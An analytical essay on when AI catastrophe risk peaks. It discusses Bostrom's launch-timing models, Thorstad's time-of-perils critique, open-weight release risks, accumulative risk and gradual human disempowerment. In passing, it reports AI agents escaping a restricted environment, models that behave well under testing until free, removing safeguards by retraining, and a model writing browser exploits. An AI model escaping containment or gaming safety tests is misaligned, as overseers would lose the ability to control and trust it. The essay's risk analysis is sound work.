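Anyone who expects danger to peak soon after AGI is making a claim about the shape of a curve. The curve shows the hazard rate δ(t), the yearly chance of catastrophe if none has happened yet. The chance of surviving until year T is

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ δ(t) dt).

The integral is the area under the curve between now and year T. When this area is small, it nearly equals the chance of catastrophe. For example, an area of 0.105 gives a 10% chance.

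Risk curves with very different shapes can give the same total risk. A 10% risk spread evenly over a century means a hazard rate of about 0.1% a year. If the whole 10% falls within five years, the rate is about 2.1% a year during that period and zero afterwards. A five-year emergency effort could address all of the concentrated risk but only about a twentieth of the evenly spread risk.

Most of the risk could come after the hazard rate has peaked. Suppose the rate is 2% a year for the first five years after AGI and 0.2% a year for the next 95. The chance of a catastrophe is then 9.5% in the first five years and 15.7% in the next 95. Relaxing after the first years could therefore be a mistake even if they are the most dangerous.

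### State risk and transition risk

Villagers who live below a cracked dam face a state risk, because a flood might break the dam in any year and their danger grows with the time they spend there. If they must drain the reservoir through an old tunnel to replace the dam, they also face a transition risk. The tunnel might collapse and drown them, but they face that danger only once, however long they have lived in the village.

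Moving quickly reduces the state risk because the villagers spend fewer years under the cracked dam, while waiting reduces the transition risk only if they use the time to strengthen the tunnel.

Humanity faces state risks from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and the misuse of existing AI. Building a superintelligence would be a transition that might kill everyone, but if it went well, the superintelligence might protect people from the other dangers. Superintelligence might also bring its own state risk, if each year of living with such systems carried some chance that one would escape control.

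### A rule for when to launch

The simplest model of this choice assumes that a successful launch ends all danger and a failed one ends humanity. Let δ be a constant background risk per year, and let p(t) be the chance that a launch in year t succeeds. The overall chance of reaching safety by launching in year t is

W(t) = e^(−δt) × p(t).

Waiting a little longer lowers the first factor at the rate δ and raises the second at the rate p′(t)/p(t). People should therefore wait as long as

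p′(t)/p(t) > δ,

which means as long as the yearly relative gain in the chance of success is larger than the background risk. The best moment comes when the two are equal, a result that Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits to earlier work.

Take p(t) = 1 − 0.2e^(−0.1t). A launch today would fail with a probability of 20%, and the chance of failure shrinks by roughly a tenth each year. Let the background risk be 0.2% a year. At the start, a year of waiting improves the odds of success by about 2.5%, more than twelve times what it costs. The gain falls as the easy improvements run out, and it equals the cost when

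0.02e^(−0.1t) = 0.002 × (1 − 0.2e^(−0.1t)),

which gives e^(−0.1t) ≈ 0.098 and t ≈ 23 years. By then the chance of a failed launch is about 2%. The overall chance of reaching safety is 93.6%, compared with 80% for launching at once.

On these numbers, waiting a few years matters much more than settling whether 20 or 30 years would be best. The first five years of waiting raise the chance from 80% to 87%. Launching ten years too early gives 92.1%, and launching ten years too late gives 92.9%.

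The result is far more sensitive to the background risk.

| Background risk per year | Best delay | Chance that the launch fails | Overall chance of reaching safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30 years | 1.0% | 96.1% |
| 0.2% | 23 years | 2.0% | 93.6% |
| 1% | 8 years | 9.1% | 84.0% |
| 2.5% | None | 20% | 80% |

If the chance of failure shrinks at a rate k, it is best to launch when that chance has fallen to δ/(k + δ). This threshold does not depend on the initial risk. Starting from 50% instead of 20% would lengthen the wait to 32 years, but people would still launch at a 2% risk.

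This matters when different people face different background risks. A government that sees a 1% chance each year of being destroyed by a rival would, by the same rule, launch at a 9% risk of killing everyone, although humanity as a whole should wait until the risk falls to 2%. Competition can make this worse. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan notes that standard investment theory predicts delay when a decision's outcome is very uncertain, yet the United States and China are speeding up their AI investment while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. Tan explains this by modelling the race as a game in which each side tries to move first.

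The rule cannot show that danger is concentrated around the launch, because it assumes that danger ends with a successful launch. By contrast, Bostrom describes a model by the economist Charles Jones in which AI speeds up growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year that people use it. The danger in that model has no peak, and the planner instead has to decide how many years of growth are worth the accumulating risk.

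### Bostrom's surgery comparison

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation being considered by a patient with severe heart disease. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which some critics have used. The patient might die on the operating table, but without surgery her disease will kill her fairly soon. She can wait for a better surgeon, though each day of waiting carries a small risk of a fatal heart attack.

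The disease in this comparison is ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to find cures for disease and ageing. He asks what timing would be best for people alive now, setting aside anyone born later.

He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If it succeeded, everyone would face the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. With a probability x that an immediate launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy if

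(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or if x is below about 97%. This startling number depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If a successful superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The table below, with figures from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the best delay if research cuts the risk by 10% a year. Each row adds an assumption to those in the row above.

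| Assumptions | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after success is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years matter less in a long life | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

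Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. The last row takes this risk aversion into account, which makes the best policy only slightly more cautious.

As safety research gets faster, the best delay before launch first lengthens and then shortens. With an initial risk of 50% and no adjustments, the best policy is to launch immediately if research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, because people would die of old age during the wait while the risk barely fell. The best delay is 9.4 years if research cuts the risk by 10% a year, and 3.9 years if it cuts the risk by half each year. The case for launching immediately follows from the premises, though many readers will find it hard to accept that slow progress on safety is a reason to gamble everyone's life at even odds.

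With an initial risk of 20% and nearly the same rate of progress, the launch rule gave a delay of 23 years, while Bostrom's calculation gives eight months. The results differ mainly because the launch rule's background risk was a 0.2% yearly chance that humanity would end, whereas Bostrom's is the yearly chance that a person dies of any cause, which he sets at 2.5%.

That 2.5% seems too high for the near future. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 1% of a world population of roughly eight billion. Bostrom gets a higher rate because he spreads deaths evenly, so that someone with 40 years left has a one-in-40 chance of dying each year, but most people alive today will die decades from now. Using 1% in his formula lengthens the eight-month wait to almost nine years. That still fits his general finding that the best delays are often less than ten years,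 but it would be a very different policy from waiting eight months.

### Moving quickly, then pausing

Safety research may not progress at a steady pace. Bostrom expects moderate progress before AGI exists, because researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have a system ready to deploy, he expects faster progress, because they could examine that system under restrictions and use it to help with the research. He expects progress to be very fast for weeks or months, then fairly fast for about a year, and slower after that.

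On these assumptions, the best policy is often to develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of the cases he calculates, people should even speed up AGI development to reach the period of fast safety progress sooner.

This advice works only if people can safely contain a dangerous system while they study it. OpenAI's agents escaped from their restricted environment twice in the summer of 2026, so a catastrophe could happen during the pause meant to prevent it. The advice also works only if someone is able to pause. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading developer is probably only a few months ahead, which limits how long it could pause on its own.

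He also models safety tests. The developer starts with no idea whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between, and runs a new test each time research has cut the risk by a fifth. A system with a 20% risk has a 20% chance of failing each test, so the tests are better at identifying very dangerous systems than at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one. Under these assumptions, the developer should launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance. The model leaves out the case that most worries Yudkowsky, in which a system recognises the tests and behaves well until it is free.

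Bostrom does not claim his calculations settle policy. He lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as driving research into secret military projects. Computers could also keep improving during a pause, so that AI would advance explosively when it ended.

### Objections to counting only people alive now

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. He thought the difference was enormous, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. If only the remaining years of existing people count, killing everyone is just slightly worse than killing 99%. Bostrom's calculation counts only those years, so it gives no special weight to the permanence of extinction, which is the reason for treating irreversible errors differently from other disasters.

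Bostrom chose this limit knowingly. In a preface to the online version, he wrote that he had also planned to analyse what timing would minimise existential risk, but had left this for later work that might never get done. He notes that his 2003 paper showed that very long delays could be best if future generations count and waiting makes humanity more likely to survive.

Bostrom's figures require giving no weight to future people. A defender could reply that the 62 million people who die during a year of delay are real, while future people exist only if others create them. Many people feel a stronger duty to a dying neighbour than to someone who may never be born. But that only justifies giving the living extra weight. Even a small weight on future people could change the answer if the future might contain far more people than are alive today.

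Existing people also care about what happens after they die. Bostrom notes that a grandmother who would gain from an early launch might prefer a later one for her grandchildren's sake. He thinks younger people's concern for their parents could roughly cancel this out. That may be right for family affection, but it does not cover people who want humanity to continue for its own sake. Bostrom mentions this preference but leaves it out of the model.

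The surgery comparison is also weak because a heart patient consents to risk her own life, whereas a developer who launched a superintelligence would risk everyone's life without their consent. People's interests differ greatly, because the old and the sick have little to lose from an early launch while the young and healthy have time to wait. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off would favour launching earlier. But the consent of the worst-off would not justify risking everyone else's lives.

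Weaker AI or ordinary medicine might also offer a safer way to slow ageing, which would let people wait longer for superintelligence without dying first. Bostrom accepts this and suggests that a delay of 50 years might make sense if people became confident that age-related decline would soon fall by 90%. But he doubts that death rates will drop quickly, since new treatments must go through long clinical trials.

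### Why the hazard has to fall

When future generations do count, any steady risk is fatal in the long run, however small. At 0.1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand. If the rate instead started at 0.1% and halved every century, the total risk over all future time would be about 13%.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) builds an economic model on this fact. In the model, catastrophe is certain unless the area under the hazard curve is finite, which roughly means that the hazard rate must fall towards zero, and fast enough. A rate proportional to 1/t, for example, would approach zero, but the area under it would still grow without limit.

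In the simplest version of the model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology. Humanity has to pass through a series of levels, some of them very dangerous. Moving through every level twice as fast would halve the time spent at each one, and so halve the hazard added up over time. Stopping at any level would make an eventual catastrophe certain. If the world returned to its condition in 1924, the yearly risk might drop at first, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

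This does not explain why later technology should be safer. The paper's explanation is that societies grow richer. A poor society accepts danger to get more goods. As it grows richer, it gains less from extra goods and has more to lose, so it spends more on safety. The hazard rate could therefore rise and then fall. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and some have found a similar one in models of pollution. In the paper's model, the hazard rate falls fast enough for long-term survival only if extra consumption loses its value quickly as people grow richer.

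In one illustrative model, the risk is 0.1% a year now and starts falling in about 25 years. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely in the model is about 65%, and jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise it by 0.7 percentage points. Some of the inputs were chosen to make the curve easy to see on a graph, so the date of the peak is not a forecast.

Speed is less helpful if the danger comes from introducing new technologies rather than from living with them. Suppose developers move twice as fast. If the hazard rate also doubles, the total risk stays the same, because each stage lasts half as long. If haste makes them careless and the hazard rate quadruples, the total risk doubles. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a wise safety policy could often make speed beneficial even in this case, but they say other plausible models would probably give a different answer.

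Their argument concerns speeding up all technology together, including vaccines, detection and whatever else makes people safer, so it would be a mistake to use it to defend racing towards superintelligence. In one of their own examples, technology advances faster while safety measures keep to their old schedule, and survival goes from possible to impossible. A company that doubles its pace on AI while governments and safety researchers continue as before is much closer to this example than to their main result.

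The argument also assumes that governments respond well to risk, though sometimes after a delay. The authors acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their conclusion.

### Thorstad and the time of perils

The time of perils hypothesis is that existential risk is high for a limited period and will then be very low. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the idea, imagining civilisations that either learn to limit their new technologies in time or perish. The belief that AI risk peaks soon after AGI is a version of this hypothesis in which the high-risk period is very short.

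The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the hypothesis in *High risk, low reward*. He starts from a simple model in which each century of human life has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth only four centuries like ours if the risk is 20% per century, but 999 if it is 0.1%. Someone who thinks the risk is high and will stay high must therefore think humanity probably has a short future.

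This limits the value of preventing a catastrophe now. If humanity survives this century, the value of the century plus the expected value of all later ones is v/r. Eliminating this century's risk raises the chance of getting v/r by r, so the gain is r × v/r = v, the value of one century, however high the risk is. That is a great deal, but much less than the astronomical value many philosophers assign to preventing extinction.

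The conclusion is very different if there is a time of perils. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century after it, removing this century's risk is worth 200 centuries. So anyone who believes that the present risk is high and that reducing it matters more than almost anything else relies heavily on the risk falling later.

Thorstad finds the evidence for this claim weak. Riley Harris's summary of the paper lists three arguments that Thorstad rejects. The first is that human wisdom will catch up with human power, an argument nobody has stated precisely. The second is that people will settle other planets, which would do little against hostile AI or bioterrorism. Thorstad considers the third, based on the Kuznets curve, the best, but he objects that an early version of the model linked risk to consumption, when risk plausibly comes from technology. He also doubts that societies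 will behave as well as the model requires.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their current model survives the criticism. In one respect it clearly does, because technology raises the hazard directly in this version. The doubt about behaviour remains, because the model's conclusion that a rich society would make itself safe depends on that society being sensible, and the model cannot show that ours is.

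One reader of Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper complained that the paper mentions AGI only in a footnote, although AGI is the main reason many people believe in a time of perils. This reader argued that an aligned superintelligence would protect humanity from other threats, so the risk would drop sharply. Another reader, who doubts that such an AI is coming, defended the omission because refuting the argument would take a long discussion. Both seem right. Thorstad has not refuted the AI version of the hypothesis, and its supporters still have to show that the protection would last. An AI powerful enough to keep the risk near zero for thousands of years would also be very hard to remove if it turned out to be flawed.

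History is only a limited guide to how risk will change over time. Humanity has survived natural disasters for so long that they alone cannot have posed a high risk of extinction, so if the risk is high now, it must have risen recently. Because we have seen only the rise so far, it could be the first half of a peak or the start of a permanently more dangerous world.

### Adopting a technology slowly while learning about it

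Launch models treat deployment as a single event, whereas *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that spreads from one sector of the economy to another while society learns whether it is harmful. Caution is valuable at the start because some sectors may be unable to give the technology up once the damage appears. Acemoglu and Lensman find that the best adoption path is gradual and usually starts slowly before speeding up.

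An example with invented numbers shows the effect of learning. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology has a 25% chance of showing signs of danger in any year. After five years without such signs, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen to under 6%. Society can limit the technology to a few sectors at first, when it knows least about the danger, and then use it more widely.

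In the economists' model, faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, contrary to a common intuition. This happens when the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, so that mistakes do more harm as it improves. Unregulated businesses adopt too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, the economists tentatively favour a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors.

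The economist Joshua Gans (2024) accepts that harm from new technology may be irreversible, but he wants governments to make AI adoption easier to reverse, for example by changing institutions and infrastructure. In a version of the same commentary, published in the Oman Observer as *The right way to regulate AI*, he calls for more small experiments that could reveal harm while people can still limit it. He rejects the idea that people must either accept AI or do without it.

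This advice is sensible for schools, hospitals and offices, where small trials usually reveal the sort of harm that wider use would cause. A hospital that kept its paper records could also drop a bad AI system fairly easily. Small trials would reveal less about the risk of takeover, because a system might behave well until it had a better opportunity.

### Measured inputs and guesses

The precision of these results can hide how little anyone knows about some of the inputs.

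| Input | Value used | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths worldwide | 170,000 a day | Population statistics |
| Death rate of healthy people aged 20–25 in rich countries | 0.05–0.08% a year | Population statistics |
| Remaining life without superintelligence | 40 years | Rough subtraction of the median age from life expectancy at birth |
| Natural extinction risk | Below 1 in 870,000 a year | Estimate from past natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammals |
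| How quickly extra consumption loses value | 1.5 on a standard scale | Estimates from ordinary economic behaviour |
| Present existential risk from human activity | 0.1% a year | A guess that Trammell and Aschenbrenner take from the economist Nicholas Stern |
| Chance that a launch today would fail | 1% to 99% | Guess |
| Yearly reduction in that chance | 0% to 99% | Guess |
| Life expectancy after a successful launch | 1,400 years | A real death rate, applied to a cure for ageing that does not exist |

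Even the better inputs may not be suitable for these models. Economists have estimated how the value people place on extra money changes as they grow richer, but using those estimates to infer how much a society would pay to avoid extinction is a large extrapolation.

Expert estimates of the background risk vary a good deal. Thorstad quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, and a 2008 conference's median estimate of a 19% chance of human extinction by the same date. Spread evenly, each comes to roughly 0.23% a year, close to the 0.2% in the worked example. But Ord's estimate includes the risk from AI itself, which does not belong in the background risk of waiting to build it. Excluding that risk would lower the rate and lengthen the best delay, which would be 30 years at a rate of 0.1% a year.

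The rate of safety progress is the most troublesome guess, because the benefit of waiting depends on it. METR can compare how fast AI models improve on benchmarks, but nobody has a comparable measure of the chance that a superintelligence would turn against people. Researchers can count the faults they have fixed in existing models. To estimate that chance, p(t), they would also need to know how many faults remain and which would matter in a system that could take over.

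## Irreversible change without a single decisive error

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can withdraw it, as OpenAI did with its research model after the attack on Hugging Face. A company loses that ability once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the company's permission, and nobody can make everyone delete their copies. Whether this irreversible step is also an error depends on what the model turns out to be able to do.

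### A dangerous ability discovered after release

GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a recent example. On 21 August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged it capable of many of the coding tasks that companies pay Anthropic for (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*). More than two months later, a report listed in *Open-weight models*, by the AI research institute Epoch AI, showed that it could also turn security fixes for the Firefox web browser into working attacks. The code for a fix can become public before users receive the update, which gives attackers time to identify the flaw and exploit it. GLM-5.3 produced one-click attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each.

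If Z.ai had kept the weights to itself, it could have started blocking such requests for every user at once. It can still publish a safer version, but an attacker will keep the old one. Websites can delete their copies, which would deter casual users. Governments can punish companies that offer the model, though this does little to stop someone from running it in private. Users could also train away the model's safeguards, as Nielsen feared they would with Evo 2.

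Fixing whatever the model can attack is more promising. Firefox's developers could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. That change might take weeks, and it would protect users against every model with this ability. Defences against engineered viruses would take years, so publishing a model that could design such viruses might be an irreversible error.

People may get some warning, because closed models usually gain abilities before open-weight ones. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. Its October estimate for cyber skills was six to seven months. A developer that found a dangerous ability in its closed model could therefore tell defenders months before anyone could download a model that had it. This helps only if developers look for dangerous abilities and report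 them. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost half, so defenders may have longer than these estimates imply.

Open release also has large benefits. When commercial models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the July attack, it turned to GLM-5.2, an earlier model from the same family. Outside researchers can examine an open model in ways its maker might not allow, and competition from open models gives customers more choice. Open release spreads power, which fits Carlsmith's advice to keep any single AI agent from being able to take over. Because nobody can recall the weights, a clinic or small business can rely on the model without the risk that a company will cut it off.

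These benefits seem to justify releasing models whose worst abilities defenders can handle. They are a weaker reason to release a model that might help someone do permanent harm. A developer can spend another three months testing such a model and still publish it, but cannot undo the release.

### Kasirzadeh's two types of existential risk

Some philosophers and AI researchers worry about permanent harm that, unlike the publication of a model's weights, nobody chooses and that doesn't happen on a particular day. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts this with the usual picture of existential catastrophe as what Toby Ord calls "a single decisive event". She calls a risk decisive if the harm would come from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence taking over. She calls it accumulative if many smaller disruptions would gradually weaken society until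 a further event caused an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh's mechanism has four steps. An AI system causes a local disturbance, for example by giving a bank bad estimates of risk. The disturbance spreads because other institutions depend on the bank. Their reactions make it worse, much as the failure of one power station can overload others. Each round leaves society with less money, trust or spare capacity for the next, until a shock that it could once have absorbed pushes it past a threshold. She allows for partial recoveries, but society becomes more fragile overall.

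She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard for people to agree on basic facts. Governments watch their citizens closely, and citizens trust them less. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust one another fail to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

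The story supports her argument less than it seems to, because the trigger is so large. Losing electricity on three continents at once might ruin a healthy society too. A better test of the accumulative hypothesis would be a shock that would ruin a weakened society but not a healthy one.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points out how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic does show that a local problem can become global within weeks, but not that the world would be unable to recover. Connections also help with recovery, because undamaged regions can send food, engineers and spare parts. AI could plausibly make societies more fragile, but it is much harder to show that a collapse would be permanent.

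Another objection is that nobody could predict how so many small disruptions would interact. Kasirzadeh takes this as a reason for better monitoring. She wants separate bodies to watch each sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI. But she acknowledges that identifying the warning signs of an approaching threshold is an open problem. Testing models one at a time would not be enough, because each could pass and they could still be harmful in combination.

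None of the disruptions in her story requires AGI. If she is right, some of the damage could build up before AGI arrives, and the collapse might happen when AI itself is not changing much.

### How people could lose influence while the economy grows

In Kasirzadeh's story, people can see that things are going wrong, but the decline that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* could look like prosperity. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed human work and thought. People have never seen a society without this need, so they may underestimate how much it protects them.

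In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of economic output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to labour. Workers earn money by being useful and spend it on what they want, which gives businesses a reason to provide it. For example, a café owner has a reason to sell good coffee because her customers have wages to spend.

Suppose AI systems become better and cheaper than people at almost every job. Firms that replace their staff undercut firms that don't, and firms that let AI make quick decisions overtake those that wait for a human to approve each one. Young people stop training for work they expect to lose. As wages shrink, people control a smaller share of spending, and producers turn to customers with more money, many of which may be businesses run by AI.

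This need not make people poor. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment if people stay comfortable, perhaps through government payments, but have little say in what the economy produces. They call it absolute disempowerment if people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy.

Culture might change in a similar way. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat material could keep an idea in circulation even if it harmed everyone who believed it. An early and almost harmless example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models.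 A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company. Even *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of online notes sceptical of the paper's main conclusion, calls the point about culture a great one.

States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly in arguing that this need pushed rulers to give their subjects schools, rights and a say in government. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Taxes on AI companies could have the same effect. AI could also replace officers who might refuse orders, and help a government detect a planned protest and stop it before it began. Elections could continue while officials relied on AI systems to draft, interpret and enforce laws that few citizens understood.

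### Why each loss makes the next harder to reverse

Kulveit and colleagues argue that anyone with power in one area can use it to gain power in another. The state may therefore be unable to repair the economy, and public opinion may be unable to repair the state. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its profits to influence both governments and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers could likewise spend some of those profits on lobbying and advertising that make it easier to replace more workers.

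Fixing one weakness can also create another. If AI takes most jobs, the government might tax AI companies to pay every citizen an income. This would solve the immediate problem of poverty, but a government that once relied on its citizens for revenue would now be paying them, so they would have less leverage over it just as they came to need it more. If it later cut the payments, they could still vote against it, unless it had also undermined elections, but they could not threaten to withhold taxes or labour.

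Humanity would end up in a position like that of the old man who signed away his house and power of attorney, but it would get there gradually, through decisions that might each be reasonable. A hospital that uses AI to read scans may save lives, and a minister who asks an AI system for advice may write better laws. This could happen even if no AI system seeks power and every system does exactly what its users ask.

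The paper proposes that governments measure human influence, tax AI revenue, require human oversight of critical decisions and limit what AI systems may own. It predicts that such limits will mostly be stopgaps, because they give up some of the benefits of AI and countries that adopt them could fall behind countries that don't. It also says that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. The proposals are hard to assess because the paper's reasons for expecting limits to fail would apply to most other remedies too.

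### Resistance, ownership and votes

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed one of the paper's authors for 80,000 Hours, reported that some readers thought the paper had identified a neglected problem, others found its scenarios very unlikely, and others thought them likely but not necessarily bad.

Public resistance is one reason to find these scenarios unlikely. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for describing feedback that makes matters worse while omitting feedback that would slow things down. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, screenwriters have used strikes and collective bargaining to demand rules on AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to follow different paths because their institutions differ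 so much. If he is right, others might be able to learn from a mistake made in one place.

This is a fair criticism of any story in which people accept their own decline without resisting. But Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Industrial workers later won many concessions through unions, largely because factory owners still needed them. People whose work AI can do more cheaply would lack that leverage, so resistance should work best before AI has replaced many workers. Jedlička also expects that AI could divide societies into hostile camps, one dependent on the AI industry and the other harmed by it. His account is a reason to doubt that people would lose power quietly, but it gives little reason to expect a good outcome.

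Another objection is that humans would still own the wealth, even though AI could concentrate it among very few people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between cheap copies might drive those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax anything above that at more than 50%.

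Ownership and votes are powerful protections as long as somebody enforces them. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots join the workforce as legal persons in 2030 and humans then become a minority of consumers and voters. Legislators would have to allow this, and they could refuse. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents and accepts that such corporations might accumulate resources. It argues that governments can redistribute the money and that other kinds of disempowerment need political remedies.

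Kulveit and colleagues would reply that redistribution makes people depend on the state. They also cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. People can also keep legal authority without controlling the decisions made under it. The British king gives his assent to every Act of Parliament but does not decide what is in it. An investor who cannot follow what her AI managers do, and who would lose money by overruling them, might end up in much the same position.

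The objection does succeed against the claim that gradual change would probably disempower everyone. Bales argues similarly about AI takeover in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. The most radical kinds of human disempowerment, he finds, would require AI to become extremely powerful, and the case for expecting this is speculative. Extreme concentration of wealth and power in a small group of people seems more likely, and it could still permanently disempower everyone outside that group.

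### Why dependence on electricity is not a disaster

People could not give up electricity without enormous loss of life, yet hardly anyone regrets adopting it. The width of British railway track is a milder case. Jedlička notes that Parliament settled a long dispute over it with the Gauge Act of 1846. Changing the width now would be extremely expensive, but few passengers would want to. Almost any successful technology becomes hard to abandon, so irreversibility is weak evidence that a change was an error.

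Dependence on a technology can be benign if the people who depend on it can still change how it works. Voters can close coal plants, break up an electricity company or regulate its prices, and the engineers who run the grid can strike. Electricity doesn't enable anyone to do without those voters and engineers. Heavy dependence on AI could be equally benign if people kept the ability to replace the systems and their owners. It would be an irreversible error if they lost that ability and the systems stopped serving them.

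Matthew Barnett, replying to Kulveit's forum post about the paper, asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial point of view. He pointed out that the aristocracy lost influence in the industrial revolution and that people do not generally regard this as bad. The comparison is reassuring about losing rank, but it is less reassuring about losing protection, because former aristocrats lived among other humans who had similar needs and extended the same rights to them. It is not clear that AI systems, or the few people who owned them, would do the same for everyone else.

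### The date of the harm and the last chance to prevent it

These slower processes complicate the claim that the danger is greatest just after AGI, because the harm from an irreversible error can come long after the last moment at which people could have avoided it without unacceptable sacrifices. The gap might be days in a sudden takeover, but it could also be decades. For example, the last chance to prevent copying of a model's weights is just before they are published, even if nobody misuses the model for years.

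Kulveit and colleagues quote a forecast that gives separate dates for the loss of control and the deaths that follow. The AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote in 2024 that there was a 50% chance of humanity gradually ceding control to AGI in a way that led to extinction. He put 40 of those 50 percentage points in the years from 2030 to 2040, and expected the last survivors to die between 2040 and 2050. These are one person's guesses, but on his forecast, dating the catastrophe by the deaths instead of the loss of control would place it about a decade later.

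An example with invented numbers shows how a longer gap could arise. Suppose human influence over the economy and the state falls by 4% a year after AGI. People can reverse the decline while they have at least half their original influence, but they suffer no serious hardship until they have only a fifth of it. Since 0.96¹⁷ ≈ 0.5 and 0.96³⁹ ≈ 0.2, they lose the ability to recover after about 17 years and begin to suffer serious hardship after about 39. If reforms take ten years to have any effect, people must begin them by year seven, 32 years before the hardship starts.

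In this example, the hazard rate peaks within two decades of AGI if each catastrophe is dated to when people lose their last chance to prevent it, and in the fourth decade if it is dated to when people suffer. Two forecasters could therefore agree on everything that will happen and still seem to disagree about when the risk is highest. The earlier date is more useful for deciding when to act. As Bostrom wrote in 2002 about slow catastrophes of this kind, "near-term choices may determine" whether humanity starts on a path that leads to one.

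That does not show that the last chance will come soon after AGI. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that institutions adopt AI over decades, people may keep their leverage for just as long. There may also be no definite last chance, because turning back could get a little harder each year until no one was willing to do it. The last chance would come early in countries that quickly automated their armies and police, or gave AI systems property rights that they could not easily withdraw, and later in countries that kept those decisions open.

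Wages could be a misleading guide to how much time is left. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Voters might see their pay rising and conclude that the warnings were wrong, when they had the most power to act on them. Better measures would probably be the share of tax revenue that comes from human work, the share of important company decisions that AI systems make, and the number of human police and soldiers.

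## Hydrogen bomb tests: calculating before an irreversible experiment

If people lose influence slowly, they will at least have years of data on wages, taxes and elections to study. The physicists who designed the first atomic bomb, by contrast, were planning an experiment that, as far as they knew at first, might destroy the world within moments. Nobody could have learned from that failure, so they tried to rule it out by calculation.

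### Could a bomb set the air on fire?

An atomic bomb releases energy by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. Light nuclei can also release energy by fusion, the joining of nuclei. Because they repel one another, they fuse only when they collide at very high speed. This requires extreme heat, which a fission bomb produces.

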